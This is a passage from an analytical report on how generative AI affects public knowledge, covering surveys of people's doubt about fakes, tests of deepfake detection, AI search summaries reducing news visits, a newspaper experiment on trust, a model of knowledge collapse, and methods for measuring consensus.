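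In court, claiming that evidence is fake can have procedural value even if the judges reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander at the International Criminal Court who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the audio. The claim helps the commander, presumably because the prosecution has to use time and expert witnesses to prove the recording genuine. An opinion survey would not measure this burden on the prosecution.

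### Feeling lost and being wrong

Disorientation is people's own sense that they cannot tell facts from falsehoods. People can feel more or less disoriented than their actual discernment warrants. A careful reader who knows how convincing fakes are may feel lost but still check claims and judge them correctly, while someone who feels sure of their judgment may routinely share fakes.

Surveys are an inexpensive way to measure this doubt. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 37% found it difficult to know whether the information they came across was true, and 43% said the same of candidates' statements. Only 20% thought it easy to verify information from AI. The security company Malwarebytes, which surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States and four European countries, found the largest change over time. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can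 no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share who say they can't tell real from AI-made content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. Malwarebytes sells protection against online fraud, which is a reason for caution about how high these shares are. The 19-point rise is too large to be chance if both samples were of similar size.

American polls give a much more optimistic picture, in large part because of their wording. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% were at least somewhat confident in summer 2025 that they could recognise AI-made text, images or video. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* put the figure at 71% that November, but this poll asked only about video, offered more grades of confidence and apparently had no "not sure" option. Video is very unlikely to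 have become easier to judge than other content in three months. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) describes a survey of social media users in which 44% were confident. A single disorientation figure therefore means little, and only changes measured with identical wording are worth following.

AI-generated images have become harder to recognise. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports for the research group Epoch AI that American adults recognised pictures from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. "I can't tell" is therefore a more accurate answer about recent pictures than it was about the early ones. Part of the rise in disorientation may just be people noticing this, and the confident majority in Verasight's polls looks like the larger worry.

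Tests differ considerably, though, in their pictures and participants. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-made video clips without sound. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) used still images of everyday and more unusual scenes, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) used faces. The shares below come from the studies, and for consistency d′ and c are calculated from them with the formulas above.

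| Test | Real items judged real | AI-made items judged real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 43% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Everyday images (*Bridging the Gap*) | 80% | 42% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Unusual images (*Bridging the Gap*) | 79% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Portraits, young adults (*Frontier vision-language models*) | 86% | 15% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Discernment ranges from poor to good, and none of these groups leaned towards calling things fake. Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues judged slightly more than half of all clips real, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that they were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic. They did often mistake real footage of nature for AI. They judged clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a typed description to be real 57% of the time, not far below the rate for real footage.

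These tests don't show a general slide into disbelief. The surveys that show growing unease don't measure disbelief, since a person who can't tell whether a picture is real may accept it anyway. Finding out whether c is changing would require repeating the same kind of test every year on fresh samples.

The Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026 is one of the few surveys to ask people how confident they are and then test them. The Nation (2026) reports that most Americans were highly confident they could spot AI images, and that 80% of those aged 18 to 34 then got only half of a headshot test right. The test had just two pairs of pictures, so half right meant one correct answer, which is weak evidence of anyone's ability. Still, measuring confidence and accuracy in the same people is the right design, because researchers can then count those who are confident but wrong separately from those who are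 unsure but right.

Asking people whether a fake has fooled them is no substitute, because anyone who was completely fooled would say no. The Scripps News article *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a poll in which the 43% are voters who found out that they had been fooled.

### How many fakes would justify the doubt

More fakes are in circulation, so in principle people should doubt more. The town example shows how many fakes it would take to justify the extra doubt. The table gives the share of items that residents judge correctly, assuming they accept true items and reject false ones at the same rates as before.

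| Share of items that are false | Before the warning | After the warning | If they believed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 61% | 95% |
| 25% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% | 25% |

A warning that lowers belief in true and false claims equally improves judgment only if more than half of the claims people see are false. The threshold is lower in the real experiments when the warnings reduce belief in false claims more than in true ones. If a point of rating counts the same on either kind of claim, the fact-checks that named a culprit in the American part of the study by Hoes and colleagues would improve judgment overall once more than about 23% of claims were false. For ordinary coverage of misinformation, the threshold would be about 47%. Hoes and colleagues and Tulin and colleagues both cite research suggesting that false news is a small part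 of what the average person sees, far below either threshold. If so, even the American fact-checks, which improved discernment, would have left people slightly worse informed for as long as the effect lasted.

The last column of the table is a problem for anyone promoting discernment, because when 5% of items are false, a person who believes everything makes more correct judgments than the town does in either state. But counting correct judgments treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not. If accepting a false item is k times as bad as rejecting a true one, the warning does more good than harm when the share of false items exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 5% if accepting a false item is 19 times as bad.

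A phone call in a grandchild's voice asking for money has a very high k, since a wrongly suspicious grandparent loses only the minute it takes to ring back. Doubting such a call makes sense even if only one in a hundred is fake. Malkoç's *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites studies in which listeners recognised cloned voices only about 60% of the time. Wrongly rejecting a notice to boil tap water is more dangerous than wrongly believing one, so k is below 1 and people should believe such a notice unless most are hoaxes.

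The share of fakes also depends on where people look. Someone scrolling through unsourced clips in the first days of a war may well see a share as high as those in the bottom rows of the table, while a subscriber to a careful newspaper sees a smaller share than in the top row. The sensible response to more fakes is to doubt the clips and keep believing the newspaper. A person who does this has better trust calibration and higher discernment across everything they see. General warnings about AI don't help people do this, because they apply equally to the clips and the newspaper.

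Doubt may prompt people to check what they see, which helps more than doubt alone. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers who visited the paper more often after a reminder about AI images seem to have reacted this way. But most checking is poor. In the survey O'Rourke describes, 60% of social media users looked for visual clues such as odd shadows or distorted hands, which the best image generators now seldom leave. Only 25% searched for the picture elsewhere.

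Using an AI model to do the checking introduces the model's own response bias. In the portrait test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-made face but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. Its discernment was far higher than that of the young adults, and its c was 0.97. If 5 of every 100 portraits online were fake, it would flag all 5, along with about 22 real ones. An earlier Claude model called two thirds of the real photographs AI, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called nearly everything real. A politician could cite a model's false alarm to dismiss a damaging but genuine photograph.

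## Withdrawal from news and shared sources

People who find they can't tell real news from fake may decide that following it isn't worth the effort of checking. Others stop visiting news sites because an AI assistant has already told them what happened. A survey that measures only how often people read the news will count both groups as lost readers.

### Four residents who read no news

Suppose a pollster asks the town's residents on how many days last week they read a news site, and four of them answer "none".

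| Resident | What is going on | What would reveal it | What the town loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has never cared about politics | Low interest | A question about interest in news | A reader it never had |
| Ben read the news daily until it began to upset him | News avoidance | A question about whether he tries to avoid news | Someone who would have passed on the notice about tap water |
| Chloe asks a chatbot every evening what happened | Replacement | A record of what she does online | Income for the site whose reporting the chatbot summarises |
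| Dev used to correct the town's wiki and now just asks a chatbot | No longer contributing | The wiki's edit history | Corrections that everyone else would have used |

Only Ben avoids news in the strict sense of doing so deliberately. Chloe may know as much as she did before, and Dev may know more. If the changes in their habits do harm, it falls mostly on other people.

*Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* separates Ana's case from Ben's, using a survey of 1,461 German internet users conducted in the two weeks before the European elections of June 2024. The survey measured consumption by asking how often people used each of 15 sources, and avoidance by asking whether they had been actively trying to avoid news lately. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that most people who often avoid news still consume an average amount of it or more, so many avoiders are regular readers taking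 a break.

A chatbot might bring some of these people back to the news, since it can leave out the war, explain the background and answer questions. In 2024 this had hardly begun to happen. About 44% of the German sample had used generative AI, but few of them used it for news or politics, and those who did already tended to have more interest in politics, more trust in news and more sources. Some results didn't fit this pattern. Most notably, people with a stronger sense of duty to stay informed used it less.

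In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, the share of people who say they sometimes or often avoid the news rose from 29% in 2017 to 40% in 2025, a relative increase of 38%. The share who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 63% in 2017 to 48% in early 2023. AI can have had almost nothing to do with that fall in interest, because ChatGPT was released only a couple of months before the 2023 survey. Nine points of the 11-point rise in avoidance had also occurred by 2022.

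The newer change is that some people are replacing news sources with chatbots. In the 2026 edition, weekly use of chatbots for news rose to 10% of all respondents and was 16% among under-35s. Chloe would be in that 10%. The figure probably understates how often people get news through AI, because someone who reads the AI-written answer at the top of a Google results page may not think of this as using a chatbot.

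### What people report and what browsers record

Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-generated answers in its search results, in 2024. They link to their sources, which readers can check. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in six countries, a third of people who had seen an AI answer in search said they always or often clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

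Browsing records show much less clicking than people report. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed one month of web browsing by a representative panel of 900 Americans, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. If a third of users clicked on a source in just half the overviews they saw, the figure would be about 17%. The countries and the wording differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. People probably remember the times they checked a source and forget the rest.

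The panel also clicked less in general, and ended their browsing more often, when an AI summary appeared. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025, from what appear to be the same data, that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

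That comparison can't establish cause, because Google shows overviews mostly for searches that a short answer can satisfy, and people might have left those pages quickly anyway. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Agarwal and Sen followed 1,000 users for two weeks and found that overviews substantially reduced clicks to other sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which seems to cover the same experiment, reports that clicks on ordinary results fell by 38%, searches that ended without a click rose by 33%, and users were no more satisfied.

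The two percentages are consistent if about 54 of every 100 searches already ended without a click. Searches with a click would then fall by 38%, from 46 to about 29, and searches without one would rise by a third, from 54 to about 72. So most searches already ended on Google's own page before the overviews, which added to an existing habit. The experiment did not test whether users ended up better or worse informed. Equal satisfaction is little evidence either way, because people who read a wrong summary and leave are usually satisfied too.

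The effect on publishers so far looks smaller. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers by the trade association Digital Content Next, which found that visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. A 10% fall is compatible with the experiment. If Google showed an overview for a quarter of the searches that would otherwise have sent readers to a publisher, and those searches lost 38% of their clicks, total visits from search would drop by 9.5%. But the association represents companies in dispute with Google, and a comparison between two years also reflects any change in what was in the news.

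Wikipedia offers a cleaner test, because anyone can download records of how readers reach its articles. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* tracked articles in several languages monthly from December 2023 to December 2024, during which Google launched overviews for English-speaking users in the United States. Traffic from search to the exposed articles fell. The estimate probably understates the effect on searches that displayed an overview, because only some readers of English Wikipedia are in the United States, the records combine Google with other search engines, and Google showed overviews for only some queries.

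By contrast, the same paper mentions that engagement rose on the discussion site Reddit. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and the overviews cite and link to it more than to almost any other site. If this explains the rise, AI summaries partly move visits from some sources to others, and which sources gain depends on which ones the AI company chooses to cite. A survey of total news use would not detect this shift.

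### Less trust, more visits

The best evidence on whether doubt drives people away from news comes from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the newspaper ran on its readers between 25 February and 9 March 2025. The newspaper emailed subscribers an invitation to a quiz and showed it in a pop-up window to 1% of site visitors. In all, 17,199 people took the quiz, 16,195 of them subscribers.

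Half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which picture in each pair AI had made. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in. Both quizzes took about four minutes. Readers got 88% of the country answers right but only 28% of the AI answers, where guessing at random among the four options (left, right, both or none) would have scored 25%. The AI quiz therefore convincingly showed readers that they couldn't tell which pictures were AI-made.

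People who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more worried about how easily someone can create and spread disinformation. They also trusted every source on the list slightly less, including the newspaper itself, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid *Bild* and three social media platforms.

Campante and colleagues put the fall in trust at 0.05 standard deviations in their 2026 slides and at 0.1 in the abstract of their 2025 working paper. The smaller figure probably refers to single outlets, for which the published figures work out at between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations. The larger probably refers to an index that averages all six outlets, which fell by 0.037 points with a standard deviation of 0.40, or about 0.09 standard deviations. Averaging removes some of the random variation in people's answers, so the same drop is larger when measured in standard deviations.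 The fall is slight on either measure. Trust in the newspaper, for example, fell by 0.02 points from 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3.

The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to records of their activity on the newspaper's site. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more visits a day than those who had taken the other version, or roughly one extra visit per person every nine days. The extra visits went to politics and economics, not to sport. The difference fell to 1.8% over the first five days, and after that it was too small to distinguish from chance.

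Subscriptions changed more slowly. Five months later, about three in every hundred people in the AI-quiz group had cancelled, compared with about four in every hundred in the other group. The share still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI-quiz group, and cancellations were roughly a third lower. The difference amounts to some 35 to 40 people, which is unlikely to be due to chance, though not by a wide margin. However, when the researchers asked how much people would pay for the newspaper, the two groups gave the same answer.

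Campante and colleagues offer a simple theory of why readers might trust a newspaper less but choose it more. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less reliable, but they do less harm to a newspaper that can check pictures than to a platform that can't. Suppose fakes raise the typical error in the newspaper's reports from 10 to 15 and in the platform's from 20 to 30. A reader who notices will trust both less but have more reason to choose the newspaper, because its advantage has grown from 10 to 15.

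The experiment provides only limited evidence about withdrawal. The quarter of readers who visited least, about once every three days, are the ones a newspaper would expect to lose. They became as worried as the quarter who visited most, but their visits didn't change and they were not detectably likelier to keep their subscriptions. Nearly everyone in the experiment was also already paying for a respected newspaper and had chosen to take a quiz for it. Someone who gets the news from TikTok and has just learned that the pictures may be fake has no equivalent place to go. The worry may not last either. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found concern no higher in the AI group than in the control group. That result is consistent with a small lasting effect, but not with one anywhere near 0.31.

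A larger experiment with the same newspaper followed in autumn 2025. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes about 150,000 subscribers in three groups. One received an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, one received an ordinary article, and one received nothing. The registration lists no results. The ordinary-article group lets researchers separate the effect of the quiz from that of getting an email from the newspaper. Because all participants were subscribers, the experiment can't show how other people would respond.

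Even with these limits, the experiment shows that trust and use can move in opposite directions. A pollster who tracked only trust would have recorded a small epistemic harm in March 2025, while visit records showed people turning to a source with a good reputation. By contrast, people use chatbots more and more but say they trust them less than news.

### How better advice can drain a shared stock

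Chloe's and Dev's choices don't harm them, and would have little effect on the town if no one else made the same choices. The harm comes when everyone makes the same sensible choice. The model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu and colleagues describes what happens then in four steps.

1. In the simplest version of the model, a decision earns nothing unless the person gets both general knowledge (how a disease works) and personal knowledge (what is different about this patient) right.
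2. Effort, e, sharpens a person's view of their own case, and so does advice from AI. The precision of that view (one divided by its variance) is Y = 1/σ² + λe + τ. Here 1/σ² is what the person knew to begin with, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches them and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice.
3. The same effort adds a little to a shared stock of general knowledge, X, which the next generation inherits. No single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so people ignore this when they decide how hard to work.
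4. The world keeps changing, and old general knowledge goes out of date. The next generation's stock is 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + Ke)), where Σ² is the amount of change and K is how much the community learns when each member puts in a unit of effort.

An estimate with precision p is close enough to the truth with probability G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Each person chooses the effort e that maximizes G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α, where e^α/α is the cost of effort and α sets how steeply that cost rises.

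AI advice raises Y without any effort, so each further hour of work adds less and people work less. X then shrinks, because people contribute less to it while the world keeps changing. A smaller X makes knowledge of one's own case less useful, which reduces effort again. The table shows where a community ends up in the long run under one invented set of values (σ² = 1, λ = 1, Σ² = 0.25, K = 100 and α = 2).

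| Accuracy of AI advice (τ) | Effort, compared with no AI | General knowledge right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 93% | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 24% | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 5 | 3% | 74% | 99% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 53% | over 99% | 53% |

Moderately accurate AI helps people a great deal, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off than they were without it. Nobody in the last row is making a mistake, because a person who worked harder would learn almost nothing more about their own case and would make no visible difference to the shared stock of knowledge.

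With these values, general knowledge dwindles as AI improves but never drops suddenly. A sudden collapse becomes possible when people respond strongly to a loss of incentive. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. It is 1 in the table, and a sudden collapse becomes possible above 4. When the stock X is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², whereas people supply effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort they supply falls faster than the effort required as X shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to nothing.

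In that regime, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it. More accurate AI raises the level needed, and beyond a critical accuracy a community loses its general knowledge wherever it starts. Acemoglu and colleagues also calculate that, for very large communities, the socially optimal accuracy approaches 1/α of the critical accuracy. An elasticity above 4 means α is below 1.25, so the optimum is more than 80% of the critical accuracy, which would leave a regulator aiming for it little room for error.

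Based on its model, the paper suggests pooling what people learn more effectively (a larger K), which always raises welfare in the model. If the stock of shared knowledge is already too small, it suggests that a regulator could suspend AI advice until the stock recovers, then permit only advice with some noise added.

### Objections to the model

Of the five objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, the political one is the easiest to accept. No company will deliberately make its product less accurate while competitors don't, and international rules on accuracy would be very hard to verify. This objection matters least to the mechanism because it concerns the remedy, and the damage could still occur without one.

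Past alarms about new technologies are a weaker objection than they seem. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had much the same worry about printing and the internet. These fears mostly proved wrong, which is a reason to start out sceptical. But the paper concedes that writing and printing stored and spread the results of thinking, while an AI agent can do the thinking. A related objection is that the model includes only two kinds of knowledge, so it leaves out new skills that AI might create, such as judging a machine's output well. No one knows how much of the losses those skills would make up for.

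The objection that AI produces general knowledge is stronger. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, has added to what every biologist can look up, and AI can also help a doctor turn one difficult case into a published report that others learn from. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In one extension of the model, AI adds its own contribution to the shared stock, and general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. In another, AI makes pooling more effective, but the long-run loss remains unless pooling improves fast enough as accuracy rises. With the values in the table, general knowledge would stay at its old level only if AI added as much to the shared stock as people did before it arrived. That is conceivable in biology but harder to imagine for knowledge that somebody has to gather in person, such as what a council decided last night.

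Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, and it is unlikely to have a single value. Licences, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning, however good the machine's advice is. People who look something up only to get a job done don't have these incentives, so the model's conclusion could hold for home repairs but fail for surgery. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model also assumes identical generations that never overlap, so it has no older people who go on teaching the young.

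*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also proposes three tests of its mechanism. Two good ones are whether public contributions hold up in fields where AI use is high, and whether people use the time AI saves them to contribute something more difficult. The third, which the paper presents as the most distinctive, is whether AI advice eventually gets worse in those fields. But flawless AI advice in 2035 would not refute the model, because the original equations hold the accuracy of AI advice fixed, and people lose out even though the advice stays excellent.

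*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a separate model that does depend on AI getting worse. It builds on the finding that AI systems trained repeatedly on their own output lose accuracy and variety. In the model, pairs of people share the benefit of joint work, and each person can do their part by hand, hand it to AI or do nothing. Using AI costs less than working by hand, but its quality falls as more people use it. With the paper's values for demanding work, everyone works by hand before AI arrives and the average payoff is 2.5. After it arrives, half use AI and the average is 2.25. People switch until AI's lower quality cancels its lower cost to the person using it, and by then they have also reduced the benefit to their partners. However, new AI systems have kept improving while AI-written text has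 spread across the web, so the decline in quality that drives this result has not yet appeared outside the laboratory.

### Question sites and Wikipedia

Contributions to shared sources are easier to count than effort, because websites record them. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public, and the answers stay up for anyone with the same problem. Acemoglu and colleagues and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* both rely on a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to the other sites. The decline has continued since.

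Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues found that experienced users cut their posting about as much as new users did, and that users' ratings of the remaining posts didn't change. If ChatGPT had removed mainly weak questions, the average rating should have risen. So the missing posts weren't just beginners' questions that the site had already answered many times, whose loss would matter less.

Wikipedia shows a similar pattern. A study by Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an encyclopedia. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this study, and two of them co-wrote it. Comparing subjects helps rule out a general loss of interest in Wikipedia, which would have affected all of them. Wikipedia depends on volunteers, and it may lose writers as it loses readers, since people who never open an article don't notice its mistakes.

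All of these figures are compatible with Dev having moved his contributions elsewhere. A programmer may now work through the same problem with a chatbot, write up the answer on the company's internal pages and tell three colleagues. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this the central difficulty in measuring the effect, because a website's records can't show what happens off the site. Even if the knowledge has only moved from an open site to a company's private pages, the public can no longer find it or correct it.

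The paper proposes studying companies or regions that adopt AI assistants at different times and counting public contributions before and after. It recommends counting people who contribute less separately from people who stop altogether, since a site can recover more easily when people contribute less than when they stop. Such a study would not yield the elasticity in the model, because it would measure how contributions respond to the arrival of AI. The model requires estimates of how private effort responds to its reward and how much of that effort would have become public.

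The harm from a decline in contributions also depends on whether AI can replace them, and programming may be the mildest case. An AI agent can work out a new answer and run the code to see whether it works. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI can generate new knowledge most reliably where a machine can check the result like this. Local news is at the other end of the range, because nobody can compute why the council closed the swimming pool. If Chloe's visits no longer help to pay for the reporter who used to ask, the chatbot will have no report of the reason to summarise.

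## How agreement forms, and when it is worth having

If everyone in a town asks the same chatbot why the council closed the swimming pool, they will soon agree on the answer, even if the chatbot had no reporting to draw on. Agreement is easy to mistake for knowledge because people who examine the same facts carefully tend to reach the same conclusions, but people also agree when they have all copied one answer.

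### Four ways to measure agreement

Researchers can measure a consensus in several ways:

- Spread is how far apart people's answers are. The standard deviation captures it, as it did for trust.
- Polarization is how far the answers gather into opposed camps. Answers with two separate peaks are called bimodal.
- Speed is how long agreement takes, such as the number of weeks between the first report of an event and the point at which 80% of people give the same account of it.
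- Perceived agreement is how many people others think agree. A pollster can ask residents to guess how many in every 100 share a view, then compare the guesses with the true number.

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray designed an index of polarization that combines identification with people like oneself and alienation from people who are different. The index is P = Σ nᵢ² nⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs of groups, where nᵢ and nⱼ are the groups' shares of the population and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Without the square, the sum would be the average distance between two people picked at random. The square gives large groups extra weight because their members have more people to identify with.

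Suppose residents rate the safety of the new bridge from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 10 (certainly safe). The table shows four ways their answers could be distributed.

| Answers | Standard deviation | Average distance between two residents | Polarization index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third each at 7, 8 and 9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 90% at 8, 10% at 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.33 |
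| Half at 2, half at 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 |

The evenly spread town has a larger standard deviation than the town with two camps, but less than a quarter of its polarization. It also has almost the same polarization as the first town, where everyone roughly agrees, so a researcher needs both the standard deviation and the polarization index. The index depends on how the researcher groups people, which is awkward when they answer on a scale of 0 to 100. *Polarization* (Duclos, Esteban and Ray, 2004) extends the measure to smooth distributions, using income as the example, so that nobody has to sort people into groups first.

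### Dating a scientific consensus

Scientists leave a record of their disagreements in the papers they cite. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used this record in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) to estimate when a scientific community starts treating a claim as a fact. The method works as follows:

1. Collect the papers on a question, usually by searching for key terms.
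2. Draw a network with a link from each paper to every other paper in the collection that it cites.
3. Use an algorithm to find communities, which are clusters of papers that mostly cite one another.
4. Calculate the network's modularity, a number for how sharply it divides into communities, and repeat this for successive periods.

Consensus has formed when modularity falls to a low level and stays there. For example, take two equally large communities of papers on whether coffee causes cancer. If papers cited each other at random, about 50% of citations would stay within a community. If 90% do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If that share later falls to 55%, modularity is 0.05, and the two communities cite each other almost as often as they would at random.

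Shwed and Bearman tried the method on claims that scientists already considered settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't, and then on two still in public dispute, about mobile phones and cancer and about vaccines and autism. Not every debate followed the same path. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012), their later reply to critics, describes climate research as a spiral in which answers quickly led to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions, while research on vaccines and autism stayed flat because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

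When the US Supreme Court heard a case on same-sex marriage in 2013, Justice Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) used a version of the method and found that researchers had reached a consensus early in the century that these children fare no differently from others.

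Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that Shwed and Bearman's method treats citations that attack a paper the same as citations that support it, so two camps that constantly rebutted each other could look united. Shwed and Bearman replied that telling the two kinds of citation apart requires expert judgment, which they had designed the method to avoid. Their reply is reasonable as long as rival camps mostly cite their own side, but checking this requires reading some of the papers.

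If most researchers ask the same AI assistant which papers to cite, their citations will concentrate on the same papers, and the modularity of the citation network could fall without any new evidence.

A low modularity score also can't show that the consensus is correct. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* defines a scientific fact as a claim that the relevant community accepts, which leaves open whether the claim is true. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, discusses a proposal by Holden Thorp of the journal *Science* to replace the phrase "scientific consensus" with "convergence of evidence". Thorp's reason is that scientists mean that independent lines of inquiry have reached the same conclusion, which is more than agreement among scientists.

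### Disagreeing about the facts or about the evidence

Two residents disagree about whether their tap water contains too much lead. If both trust the laboratory that tests it, the result will end the argument. If one believes the laboratory works for the water company, only the other will accept the result. A poll taken before the test would record the same disagreement in both cases.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2025), in *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research*, name two related problems. Epistemic polarization is the process by which opposed political camps come to hold conflicting factual beliefs. Factual relativism is a change in the status of facts, so that people dismiss inconvenient ones as just another opinion. Epistemic polarization is easier to repair, because evidence that both camps accept can still narrow the gap, whereas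 under factual relativism people judge evidence by whose side it helps.

The article presents an argument and measures neither problem. It also gives some reasons for optimism, since people still come across sources that don't share their views, and those who distrust the media don't systematically oppose journalists' goals.

In real disputes it can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement is involved. *Selective and Deceptive Citation in the Construction of Dueling Consensuses* (Beers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) traced citations of science in the argument over masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, starting from 5 million Twitter posts. Science journalists and conspiracy theorists both used scientific evidence to build rival consensuses. Many people in both camps would presumably have told a pollster that scientific studies should settle the matter.

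In an experiment, researchers could describe a study of masks to two randomly assigned groups, keeping the methods the same but reversing the result for one group, and ask how good the study is. If people rate the methods lower when they dislike the result, supporters and opponents of masks disagree about evidence as well as about masks.

### Two towns that agree

In both Northam and Southam, as in the earlier bridge example, 80% of residents say the new bridge is safe. People in Northam looked into it separately, while people in Southam all asked the same assistant. Because the two polls have identical results, no statistic computed from them, including the average, the standard deviation and the polarization index, can reveal this difference in how people reached their answers.

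The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the towns' opinions as evidence. Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a Northam resident working alone is right 60% of the time, and the assistant is right 90% of the time. If ten Northam residents independently say the bridge is safe, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If ten Southam residents repeat the assistant's verdict that it is safe, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as if only one of them had. The Southam residents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence, even though each of them is more likely to be right than any one Northam resident.

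The simplest question that could tell the towns apart is where people got their answer. If Northam residents are split equally among five sources, two residents picked at random have a 20% chance of sharing one. If 95% of Southam residents rely on the assistant, the chance is about 90%. However, people may not know their real source. A Northam resident may have read a newspaper article whose writer asked the assistant, and Guingrich and colleagues point out that people can depend on an AI for a belief while feeling that they reached it themselves. Records of what people looked up would be more reliable than their memories, as the browsing data on AI Overviews showed.

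Pollsters can also ask people for their reasons. Northam residents should mention different things, such as the load tests or the builder's record, while Southam residents are likely to give the same few points. This test is already getting harder to use, because if people in Northam ask an AI to tidy up their written answers, their reasons may sound alike even though they inquired separately.

The third test is to give people new evidence. Researchers could tell a random half of each town that inspectors have found cracks in a bridge of the same design. In Northam, people who know about the load tests can weigh them against the cracks, so opinions should shift by different amounts. In Southam, many people would presumably ask the assistant again and adopt its new answer. An update to the assistant would be a stronger test. If Southam's 80% fell to 30% in the week after an update, with no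 news about the bridge, residents had been relying on the assistant.

### An AI label that steered groups

In Southam, people asked the assistant directly. On a social media platform, people may see an AI verdict on a story along with the conclusions of earlier users who saw the same verdict. Lu, Wang and colleagues analysed this situation in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), using data from an experiment published in 2022.

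In the experiment, 480 groups of 11 people judged whether a news story was real or fake. Each member in turn recorded a first impression, looked at earlier members' verdicts, and then gave a final verdict that later members could see. A third of the groups saw an AI label before forming a first impression, a third saw it afterwards, and a third saw no label. The label was correct for 30 of the 40 stories. People working alone were right only about 51.5% of the time.

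| Share of groups whose majority was right | Label right | Label wrong | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | about 54% | about 54% | about 54% |
| Label shown before first impressions | 71% | 33% | 61% |
| Label shown after first impressions | 71% | 38% | 63% |

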